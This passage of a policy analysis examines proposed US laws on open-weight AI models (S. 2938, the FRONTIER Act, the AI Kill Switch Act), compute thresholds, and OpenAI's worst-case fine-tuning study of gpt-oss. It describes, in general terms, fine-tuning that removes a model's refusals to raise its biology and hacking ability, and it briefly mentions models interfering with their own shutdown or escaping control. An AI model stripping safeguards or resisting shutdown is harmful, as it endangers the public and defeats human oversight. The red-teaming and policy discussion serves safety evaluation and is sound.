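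The other concerns people who modify open models. A covered developer is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a covered system for use in commerce. The bill doesn't define "substantially modifies", but a small company that downloaded a model above the threshold, fine-tuned it and published the result would apparently have to join the programme itself or pay at least $1 million a day. Under SB 1047, the original publisher remained responsible for inexpensive modifications. S. 2938 might instead make each person who modifies a model answer to the Department of Energy, which would be harder for a graduate student who had never heard of the bill than for a company with lawyers.

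The two senators had earlier proposed something much closer to approval than S. 2938, which creates no licence for the Department of Energy to refuse or revoke. In September 2023 they published a one-page framework for AI legislation that called for an independent body to license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. To hold a licence, a company would have had to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment and incident reporting. The framework did not specify what the body would have to find before granting a licence, so it is unclear whether the publisher of a frontier open model would have qualified.

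S. 2938 would require the Secretary to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment. The plan would recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results, and Congress could adopt them only by passing another law. If the testers had fine-tuned models as an attacker would, their results would be useful evidence on premise 3, that nobody can put a bound on later misuse or gains in capability.

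### The FRONTIER Act: publishing weights as a "substantial modification"

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsors H.R. 9925, and its five original cosponsors include Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places more duties on larger developers. It measures size by revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months and counts affiliated companies together.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
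|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire a yearly auditor and register |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed assessor for continuing review |

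The Act defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. One of its examples is "releasing a model weight". So a company that had offered a model through its own servers and then released the weights would have to publish a second report. The drafters evidently saw that publication changes a model's risks, which comes close to accepting premise 1. But the bill doesn't require anyone to test a maliciously fine-tuned copy.

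The report does not delay the release, because the developer may publish it at the same time as the weights. It must describe any risk assessments done under the developer's safety framework, but only large developers must have a framework. A smaller lab could therefore release a frontier model's weights with almost nothing about catastrophic risk in the report. People who fine-tune a downloaded model do not seem to need a report, since a frontier developer is one that has used more than 10^26 operations in training.

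Only the very large developers would need an assessor, which the Act calls an independent verification organization. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, described the targets as a "handful of companies" in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The assessor would report at least every six months, on a schedule it chose, rather than before each release. If it found a weakness, it would recommend corrections, and the company would have 14 days to explain what it had done or planned to do. The assessor would then give its opinion of the company's answer, and the company would have to publish a redacted copy of the assessor's report.

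The company would face fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing to hire an assessor, denying it access or misleading the government, but not for failing the assessment. One clause directs the Commerce Department to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but it appears among the rules for licensing assessors and probably applies to assessors. A very large developer could publish a model's weights against its assessor's advice and face only bad publicity, unless the Secretary issued an emergency order.

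The assessor would have more to lose. The Commerce Department would have to revoke its licence if a model it had verified fell short, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer then failed to make. An assessor that discovered a new danger in a closed model could file a supplementary report and recommend tighter filters, but no correction would be adequate for weights already on thousands of computers. A prudent assessor would therefore put its warnings about an open release in writing beforehand, and would probably err towards warning. Premise 3 is not part of the Act's standard, but it could influence decisions through the assessor's fear of losing its licence.

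### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The assessor must judge whether a developer has reduced risk enough "to ensure that the anticipated benefits of a frontier model" outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

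This contradicts premise 4, because an open model with some dangerous capability could meet the benchmark if it were useful enough. The assessor would have to count a model's value to people defending computer systems. Lee was unsure whether SB 1047 allowed this.

Weighing benefits raises a separate difficulty, which invented figures can illustrate. In the earlier example, the strong model added 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack as a closed service and 0.8 points as an open release. Suppose such an attack would do $100 billion in harm, and that users gain somewhat more from the open version.

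| Form of release (invented figures) | Yearly benefit | Expected yearly harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service | $1.5 billion | $0.1 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Open weights | $2.0 billion | $0.8 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Change from closed to open | +$0.5 billion | +$0.7 billion | −$0.2 billion |

The open release passes because its benefits are more than twice its expected harm, but it is still worse than keeping the same model closed. If the company had started with a closed service and the assessor looked only at the decision to publish, the release would fail. The definition refers to the benefits and risks of the model, which favours weighing the open model's total benefits against its total harm. But the Act also treats publishing weights as a change that calls for a fresh assessment, and an assessor might reasonably take that to mean assessing only the change. A company could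 avoid this ambiguity by publishing the weights on the first day.

The figures also make the assessment look more exact than it would be. Nobody has good estimates for either column, and the Act contains no method for comparing deaths with convenience. Two careful assessors could reach results for the same open model that differ by a factor of ten.

### Whether a rival open model would count as a baseline

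A developer of open weights will often want to argue that its model adds nothing new because a similar one is already available. Two clauses in the Act's definition of catastrophic risk bear on this argument, and they are hard to reconcile.

The first covers help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon only if the help "is not publicly available". The other excludes risk from information that people can already get in substantially similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is any general-purpose model trained on broad data, whatever its size.

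Suppose a Chinese lab has published a model that gives real help with making a nerve agent, and an American company wants to release an equally capable one. The exclusion would protect the company if the same information were in a textbook, but its availability from the Chinese model would not be enough. This is stricter than SB 1047, under which information from a small model could have counted in a developer's favour.

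The clause on weapons has no such limit. The company could argue that anyone can download the Chinese model, so its help is publicly available and a second source of the same help is not a catastrophic risk. The best answer is that courts try to give every part of a statute some effect, and the words "other than a foundation model" would do very little if rival models counted under the neighbouring clause. The company might reply that the exclusion covers information while the weapons clause covers assistance, so that a list of ingredients is information but working out why a particular reaction failed is assistance. On that reading, a rival model would excuse the practical help but not the bare facts, which makes little sense if the aim is to prevent attacks. A court would probably disregard the rival model under both clauses, though the text does not settle it.

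For attacks that a model carries out on its own, the Act's only test of public availability is the exclusion for information. The company would have to argue that its release did not "materially contribute" to the harm because the attackers could have used something else, which would be hard to argue after they had used the company's model.

Ignoring rival models keeps the baseline from rising with each release. But a company might have to hold back a model when people could download one just as dangerous from someone else.

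That cost depends on the benefits, which also shrink when a rival exists. In the earlier example, a nearly equal public model cut the strong open model's added risk from 0.8 points to 0.1. At $100 billion per attack, the expected harm is $0.8 billion if the assessor ignores the rival and $0.1 billion if the assessor counts it. Suppose users would gain $2 billion in total from the new model, but only $0.3 billion more than the rival already gives them. The release then fails only if the assessor ignores the rival when measuring harm but counts it when measuring benefit. The Act does not tell the assessor how to measure benefit, so an assessor could do that.

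### What an emergency order could reach

If an assessor decides that a very large developer's model falls short of the benchmark and poses an imminent (present or impending) catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary must justify the order there. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully violates an order can go to prison for up to ten years. The Secretary can issue such an order against any frontier developer, but nobody has a duty to refer the smaller ones.

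An order issued before release could keep a model's weights private. It may restrict particular "channels of access", so the Secretary could let a company continue its hosted service but forbid it to publish the model's weights. This is the closest the Act comes to refusing an open release, and it would apply to one model at a time, for as long as the Secretary could show an imminent risk. But the Secretary would have to know about the release in advance. An assessor with access to a very large company's records would probably learn of the plan, but the Secretary might not hear of a smaller developer's release until its report came out with the weights.

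An order can do much less once the weights are public. It binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them, but not a stranger who has already downloaded the model. The Act extends an order to versions that people make by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the model, and to later models trained substantially on its outputs. This does not bind any more people, so a stranger could keep running a fine-tuned version that the developer could not publish.

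A hosting site that kept distributing the company's files after receiving notice might count as acting in concert with it, but someone independently hosting a copy on a foreign server would not. Khawam (2026) takes a similar view of export control law in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, arguing that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right points.

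The Secretary must rescind an order if the suspended activity would no longer pose an imminent catastrophic risk. Once thousands of copies of a model are in circulation, its developer could argue for lifting the order because reopening its own download page would add almost no risk. This argument is stronger for more popular models.

So the publisher of an open model could comply with the Act, even with an order issued too late, by taking down its own files. The Act reflects premise 2, that users can remove safeguards cheaply, by making publication a reason for reassessment. It addresses the irreversibility in premise 3 only by allowing the Secretary to act before publication.

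The Act would also limit other approval schemes. Federal officials, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. States could not add obligations concerning outside assessment of catastrophic risk, which the bill describes as including any requirement for "approval as a condition of" releasing a model. The auditor's certificate that SB 1047 briefly contained would almost certainly be invalid. It is less clear whether a state could still prohibit an unreasonably dangerous release without involving an outside assessor. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the clause limiting states is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, neither of which contains such a prohibition.

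### The AI Kill Switch Act: who must be able to stop a model

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The announcement from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a requirement that "developers of the most powerful AI systems" be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. If that description were accurate, critics' objection to SB 1047's shutdown duty would apply again, and no developer of a powerful open-weight model could comply.

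The definitions in U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) are narrower. The technology must have taken more than $100 million of computing to develop. A company has to do three things to become a "covered entity":

- operate the technology, or a system that contains it;
- make it available to others through a programmatic interface, a hosted service or something similar;
- earn at least $500 million from it, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year.

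A lab that only publishes weights does not seem to meet any of these conditions. It runs nothing for its users and receives little or no money from their downloads. The bill's duties make sense only for a company that runs the model, because the company must be able to stop inference (running the model to produce answers) and cut off particular users and accounts. These duties weigh against treating a download page as a hosted service, though someone could argue that it is one. A cloud company running somebody else's open model could carry out the duties on its own servers, and it would be covered if it earned enough from the model.

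The bill's effect is less certain for a company that sells access to one model and publishes the weights of another. Its sales could make it a covered entity, which would have to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity". That phrase might include the open model if it also cost more than $100 million of computing. Unlike the final text of SB 1047, the bill does not limit this duty to copies that the developer controls. It still most naturally means that a company must be able to stop what it runs, since Congress would be unlikely to require the impossible without saying so. A cautious company might want that limit in writing before publishing any weights.

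As introduced, the bill leaves most open releases alone and avoids all four premises. It requires no review before release and sets no standard for models to meet. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act only after an incident, such as a model interfering with its own shutdown, or unintended conduct that killed at least ten people or did $100 million of damage.

Within 90 days of enactment, and every year afterwards, the Secretary would have to update the definitions of covered entity and covered technology by rule. One of the factors is "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available". The Secretary could use it to confirm that publishers of weights are exempt, or could decide that publication is the most dangerous way to make a model available and extend the definitions to include them.

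If the Secretary removed the conditions on hosting and revenue, publishers above the cost threshold could not comply, and the rule would be a de facto ban on their open-weight releases. The argument for that conclusion would be much shorter than Howard's. It would need only the part of premise 3 about irreversibility, because developers required to be able to stop a model cannot stop copies that other people control, whether or not the model is dangerous. A developer could show that its model had no dangerous capabilities and still fail to comply, since the bill defines covered technology by the cost of computing. The Secretary could change that definition too, though a court might hold that a power to update definitions does not extend to replacing them.

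One exemption in the bill appears to be beyond the Secretary's power to remove. An entity is not covered if it makes the technology available for "personal, academic, or non-commercial utilization only". A publisher could try to qualify by releasing weights under a research licence, but this would exclude the businesses that now build on open models. It is unclear from the text whether the exemption depends on the licence terms or on what people do with the weights after they download them.

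## Which open models the proposed thresholds would reach

Supporters of the American bills often argue that they would not amount to a ban because they target large developers. Representative Obernolte, in remarks published by Ripon Advance, said that the FRONTIER Act "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models". If the threshold is high enough, most people who publish open models will never face review, so the reviewer's standard will not affect them.

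Most American proposals set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that figure in the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois and in the draft that became the FRONTIER Act, and S. 2938 also uses it. The AI Kill Switch Act and the later versions of SB 1047 use $100 million of computing, and the European Union uses 10^25 operations. None of these laws and bills requires approval for models above its threshold, so testing the reply means supposing that a legislature added that requirement to one of them.

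### Eight open models measured against the lines

Developers rarely publish how much computation they used to train their models. The research group Epoch AI estimates it for many models, usually from the model's size and training data or from the chips used and the length of the training run.

| Open model | Developer | Estimated training operations | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? | Above $100 million? |
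|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Moonshot AI, China | Undisclosed, probably 1–3 × 10^25 | Probably | Probably not | Unknown |
| GLM-5 (February 2026) | Z.ai, China | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Trinity-Large-Thinking (2026) | Arcee AI, US | Unknown | Unknown | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Moonshot AI, China | 5.8 × 10^24 | No | No | Probably not |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | DeepSeek, China | 4.2 × 10^24 | No | No | Probably not |
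| gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | OpenAI, US | 4.9 × 10^24 | No | No | Probably not |
| Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | Alibaba, China | 4.8 × 10^24 | No | No | Probably not |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | Meta, US | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Unclear |

Kimi K3 is the strongest model in the table and the hardest to place. Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese explainer on its training, reports that Moonshot has not disclosed the number of chips, the hours they ran or the amount of training data. According to the company, the model has 2.78 trillion weights, of which about 104 billion are active for each token. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations by multiplying the active weights by the number of training tokens and then by six. If K3 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, as its predecessor Kimi K2 did, the estimate is about 10^25 operations. If Moonshot kept K2's ratio of training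 tokens to active weights, it is about 3 × 10^25.

K3's training compute could be higher. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of training data to active weights has grown about threefold a year since 2022, and another year of that trend would put K3 almost exactly at 10^26 operations. Moonshot also used reinforcement learning after the main run, which the FRONTIER Act would count. But the Chinese article suggests that Moonshot's resources resemble DeepSeek's, with thousands of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips. Five thousand of those chips, running at 40 percent of peak speed, would need roughly a year and a half to perform 10^26 operations.

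An approval rule at 10^26 would probably have covered none of the eight models. A rule at 10^25 would have covered Llama 3.1 405B and probably K3.

The dollar line is harder to apply because it depends on what a legislature counts. Arcee spent about $20 million on its model, according to The Decoder, which is well below $100 million but was roughly half of all the venture capital it had raised. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that final runs made up only 22.6 percent of the Chinese developer MiniMax's research computing and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's. The rest went to work such as experiments and unreleased runs. If "computing to develop" a model included a share of that work, a final run of $20 million could count as about $88 million at MiniMax's ratio, which is still under the line, or $163 million at Z.ai's, which is over it.

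Compute prices are also uncertain. At the rough 2024 rate behind SB 1047, Llama 3.1 405B would have cost about $38 million to train, but cloud list prices could put the figure higher. An early version of New York's RAISE Act, published by the State Senate, would have required developers to calculate costs from average published US cloud prices, regardless of what they had paid.

### What the developer tiers add

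The FRONTIER Act imposes duties only on companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Among those companies, revenue and spending determine which ones have the larger duties.

The Act's tiers determine how closely the government watches a company. OpenAI is almost certainly in the top tier, which requires $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, counts roughly five such companies. But training gpt-oss-120b took about a twentieth of the 10^26 operations that would make it a frontier model, so OpenAI could release it without the report the Act requires for frontier models.

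The Chinese labs that specialise in open models may not reach even the middle tier, which requires $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending. Epoch AI puts spending on research computing at $216 million for Z.ai and $141 million for MiniMax, each over a year between mid-2024 and late 2025. At those rates, they would spend about $650 million and $420 million over three years. But the Act counts more than computing as spending, and these companies are growing.

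A revenue test can exempt developers of open-weight models, because a lab that gives its models away may earn very little. The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act exempted every developer with less than $50 million in revenue. The sponsors removed that condition from the lowest tier, so an investor-funded lab that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report whatever its revenue. But it could spend $1 billion and still avoid the audit and the safety framework if its revenue were low enough.

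### A small share of models and a large share of use

Nobody has a full count of open models by training computation. Epoch AI describes its database as non-exhaustive, and many recent releases have no estimate. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) lists two publicly available models above 10^26 FLOP and about 30 above 10^25 as of April 2025. Those counts include closed models, so they are upper limits for open ones.

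The reply that high thresholds spare most open models is correct by number. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone, according to Counterpoint Research. Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027. Even if that many now exist and all of them are open, which they certainly are not, there would be fewer than three of them for every 10,000 Qwen derivatives.

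But most of those small models exist because someone published a large one first. Counterpoint describes how DeepSeek used its large R1 model to generate step-by-step reasoning, then trained six smaller models on it, four built from Qwen and two from Meta's Llama. Thinking Machines, an American company, based the design of its open model Inkling largely on DeepSeek-V3 and used data generated by Kimi K2.5 later in training. An approval rule that stopped a few large releases would leave the small models already published available but reduce the supply of new ones.

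Use is also far more concentrated than publication. In July 2026, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported that the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of systems, were all open-weight. They came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. Although a rule would exempt 99.9 percent of the models on Hugging Face, it could still affect businesses that build on one of those five.

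### Why a fixed line drifts

Training runs keep growing, so a fixed compute threshold covers more models each year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found that the first model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Its median projection is about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027 and 235 (range 61 to 528) by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects 45 to 148 by the end of 2028. Both forecasts include closed models.

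Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of 4.6 a year. If K3 used between 1 and 3 × 10^25 operations and open models kept to that pace, one would cross 10^26 between the spring of 2027 and the start of 2028. Open models may well grow more slowly. DeepSeek's R1 of May 2025 took about 4.0 × 10^24 operations, and its V3.2, seven months later, took 4.2 × 10^24.

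V3.2 was nonetheless clearly the better model, which suggests drift in the other direction. As developers learn to get more from the same computation, models below the threshold come to match older ones above it. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index allows this comparison by combining many benchmark results into one score.

| Model | Access | Training operations | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
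| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |

Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as Grok 4 with roughly an eighty-sixth of the training computation. Epoch AI labels its computation figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and each score could be off by several points. Even so, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have required review of Grok 4 but not of Kimi K2.5, a comparable open model released six months later. If the purpose of approval is to keep dangerous abilities out of general circulation, the open model needed review more than Grok 4 did.

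Several things explain the gap. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that better methods and data cut the cost of developing a model of given quality to about a third each year. Moonshot AI says in *Kimi K3* that K3 turns computation into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. Smaller labs also have a strong reason to economise. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in a year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

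Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is another cause. The FRONTIER Act counts the computation used in a model's original training run and in any further training by the developer, but it does not appear to count the computation used to train the stronger model. A company could therefore train a very large model, keep it private, and publish a smaller one trained on its outputs. The published model would not be a frontier model, even though the company would be a frontier developer.

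A regulator would have to raise the threshold severalfold each year to keep the number of models above it steady, but cut it to about a third each year to keep the same level of ability above it. After three years of threefold annual efficiency gains, a level of ability that once took 10^26 operations to reach would take under 4 × 10^24, less than DeepSeek-V3.2 used.

As introduced in the U.S. Congress, the FRONTIER Act lets the responsible official raise the threshold but not lower it. The official must review it at least every two years and consider advances in efficiency, even though those advances are mainly a reason to lower it. In its commentary, the Canary Institute recommends letting the official lower it. The sponsors' choice is defensible because it stops an official from bringing small developers under the Act without a vote in Congress. But it also means the Act will cover a shrinking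 share of what capable open models can do.

### A line drawn by measured capability

A legislature could avoid both kinds of drift by setting thresholds by what a model can do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) discusses capability tests as an alternative, along with direct estimates of risk and "effective compute", which adjusts the operation count for efficiency gains. The first version of SB 1047 moved toward a capability test by covering any model that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

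To use such a threshold, someone has to decide which abilities matter and how much of each is too much. Testers then have to measure the most dangerous modified version of an open model and compare the help it gives with what people can get from existing tools. General benchmark scores cannot replace these tests, since a model may improve at mathematics and coding without becoming more useful to someone making a pathogen.

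Benchmarks are also too imprecise to decide close cases. If a legislature set the threshold at GPT-5's score of 150 on Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5 could each fall on either side of it. Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, scores 151.6, with a margin of error from 148.4 to 159.3. GLM-5 scores 146.6, with a margin from 143.9 to 153. A developer that wanted a low score could also get one by testing carelessly, whereas it would have to falsify records to hide a tenfold difference in computation.

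A company can work out before training how many operations it will use, but it can't know what the finished model will be able to do. If the threshold were based on capability, a lab could spend tens of millions of dollars on a model it meant to publish and then learn that it isn't allowed to publish it.

Not every publisher can run these tests either, least of all the owners of the 113,000 Qwen derivatives. *Training Compute Thresholds* and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) both treat computation as a first filter that picks out models for closer testing. This is sensible, but the filter has to be low enough to include the models that matter. A filter at 10^26 would probably have picked out none of the eight open models. It would have to be near 5 × 10^24 to include Kimi K2.5. A legislature can set the filter much lower than a threshold for approval,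 because models above it are tested, not refused.

### Who has to obey

Five of the eight models in the first table are Chinese, including the strongest ones. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that K3 ranked fourth among 580 models on the index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, well ahead of the next open model, GLM-5.2, which is also Chinese.

On paper, the FRONTIER Act could cover such companies, because it applies to any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce". A Chinese lab that sells access to American customers would probably qualify. But if it had no staff or property in the United States, an American court would struggle to collect a fine, and American officials would have trouble checking how much computation it had used. Moonshot has not published how much computation it used for K3, and no one outside the company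 can say with confidence whether it exceeded 10^26.

An American approval rule would therefore restrict OpenAI, Meta and Arcee much more than it would Moonshot or DeepSeek. If the rule stopped an American company from publishing a model as capable as K3, people could still download K3. American officials could act against the sites and cloud companies that distribute foreign weights, and *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source* (Feng, 2026) describes the argument over doing so that followed K3's release. That would ban models by country of origin, without requiring a review of any model.

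The European Union's AI Act has the lowest of these thresholds, so it covers more open models than the American proposals would. It imposes duties before and after release but does not require approval. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", whether or not the weights are open. According to Heim and Koessler, the provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report incidents and protect it against cyberattack. A provider could therefore release an open model such as Llama 3.1 405B without permission, though the duty to reduce risks is awkward when anyone can remove the model's safeguards.

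### What is left of the ban

An approval rule with a compute threshold would not ban all open-weight models. Even a threshold of 10^25 operations would exempt nearly every open model ever published, including several that people use more than any closed competitor. Howard's prediction that a bill would either miss the large models or block all the large open ones is more accurate, since a threshold of 10^26 has so far missed them.

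A high threshold would reduce the number of models affected, but it doesn't rebut the narrower claim that approval would ban open models above the threshold. There may be no open models above 10^26 operations yet. The first would probably appear within a year or two, and whether they could pass would depend entirely on the standard. The publisher of a model near the threshold would also have a strong reason to stop training just below it, or to distil a larger model into a smaller one. Both would weaken the rule without making the published model any safer.

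Compute thresholds cannot settle whether approval would ban open models with dangerous capabilities, because training compute is an unreliable measure of capability. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations could have dangerous capabilities, yet no American proposal would cover it. The developer of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have to convince a reviewer even if the model lacked them. A threshold based on capability would cover the first model, but it could clear the second only if testers can show that a model lacks a dangerous capability even after a determined attacker has worked on it.

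## OpenAI's gpt-oss and testing the worst modified version

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded that even this version fell short of the level it would have treated as dangerous. No law required the test, and OpenAI reviewed its own model. Still, this is the clearest example of approving a model's release because tests found that it lacked dangerous capabilities. Early versions of SB 1047 would have granted an exemption based on such a finding.

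### The line the model had to stay below

OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, tracks models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is rated "High" in one of these areas if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could find elsewhere, to create known biological threats. OpenAI can still sell access to a closed model rated High if it adds enough safeguards, as it did with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. It can add few safeguards to published weights, so a High rating would probably have ruled out the release of gpt-oss.

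The ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b was below High in all three categories. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) criticises the developers of earlier open models for testing only the published version and reporting how often it refused unsafe requests. OpenAI instead asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach High, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. It left out self-improvement because the model was far from High there and fine-tuning was unlikely to close the gap.

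### How OpenAI attacked its own model

The researchers assumed the attacker would be a technically skilled team with good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar computing budget. The team could modify a model of this size but not build one from scratch. The researchers simulated this attacker using OpenAI's most effective training methods, which few real attackers could match.

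OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with mild adjustments the model kept its general abilities. OpenAI then trained one version on specialist biology questions with access to a web browser, and another on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which contestants break into deliberately vulnerable software. It did not publish either version.

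The researchers compared the results with scores from human experts, three Chinese open models, and o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High. In biology they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker could get by working around the closed service's refusals.

### The scores

The biology tests gave mixed results. The table draws on OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and on Wallace and colleagues.

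| Biology test | Expert score used for comparison | Worst version of gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on the stages of making a threat | About 20% | Above |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 40% (average) | Above |
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between the two |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | 42% (median) | Below |
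| Fixing errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 on average.

Fine-tuning added little in cybersecurity. The fine-tuned version scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level challenges. OpenAI also had models attack five simulated computer networks from start to finish, and no model completed any of them without help.

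OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed this evidence and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI gave the most weight to debugging laboratory protocols, which is closer to what a novice would need in practice, and the model was still weak at it. A reviewer who rejected any model that matched experts on any biology test would have blocked the release on the same scores.

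### What the outside reviewers could change

OpenAI showed a draft of the study to SecureBio, METR (which evaluates AI models) and Daniel Kang, who researches AI and hacking. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent. It added training data for the model's weakest skill and wrote the test on unpublished protocols, whose answers the model could not have seen online. One reviewer thought the test on published protocols was a poor match for real laboratory work and recommended dropping it, but OpenAI rejected that recommendation.

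METR (2025), which made 17 of the recommendations, describes its role as intentionally narrow. OpenAI limited the scope to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. The reviewers commented on the method but had no vote on the release. They made the attack stronger, but OpenAI, which wanted to publish the model, chose the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged the result. The process ended in approval, so nobody knows whether it would have led the company to cancel a release.

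### How far the study answers the critics

OpenAI accepted premise 1, that a reviewer must judge the modified versions of a model that others may make. The near-zero refusal rate supports premise 2, that users can remove safeguards cheaply, although OpenAI used better tools than most people have.

The study counts against the strong form of premise 3, that nobody can bound later gains in capability. A well-equipped team tried to raise the model's hacking ability and barely succeeded. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the model's failures to general incompetence. It misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools and abandoned promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained it extensively on general tasks, so a little more specialist training could not fix this. They estimate that the model would have needed 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional set, which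 would deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

This bound depends on how thoroughly the developer has already trained the model, and other models may have more left to gain. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI announced in October 2026, is K3 with substantially more post-training (the stage after the main training run), according to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3 percent of the tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81 percent, even though Moonshot had removed hacking material from its training.

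Anyone who downloaded K3 had the same starting point as Moonshot. The company has not disclosed how much computing its extra training took, and the training may have cost far more than seven figures. But a reviewer who attacked K3 in July with OpenAI's budget could have missed most of what Moonshot got from the same base three months later.

The gpt-oss study also leaves out several things that attackers might do:

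- A government could spend far more than OpenAI's imagined attacker, or return to the earlier stage of training and teach the model the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.
- Developers keep improving the software around models. The researchers used simple tools and cite other work in which systems that divide a task among several agents do better.
- An attacker could combine gpt-oss with other models, for example by giving the open model only the steps that a closed one refuses. Wallace and colleagues list joint use with other models among the methods that might have raised the scores.

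Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. They measure whether a model can fix a laboratory protocol, which is only indirect evidence of whether a novice could use the model to make a pathogen.

### What a government reviewer would have to decide

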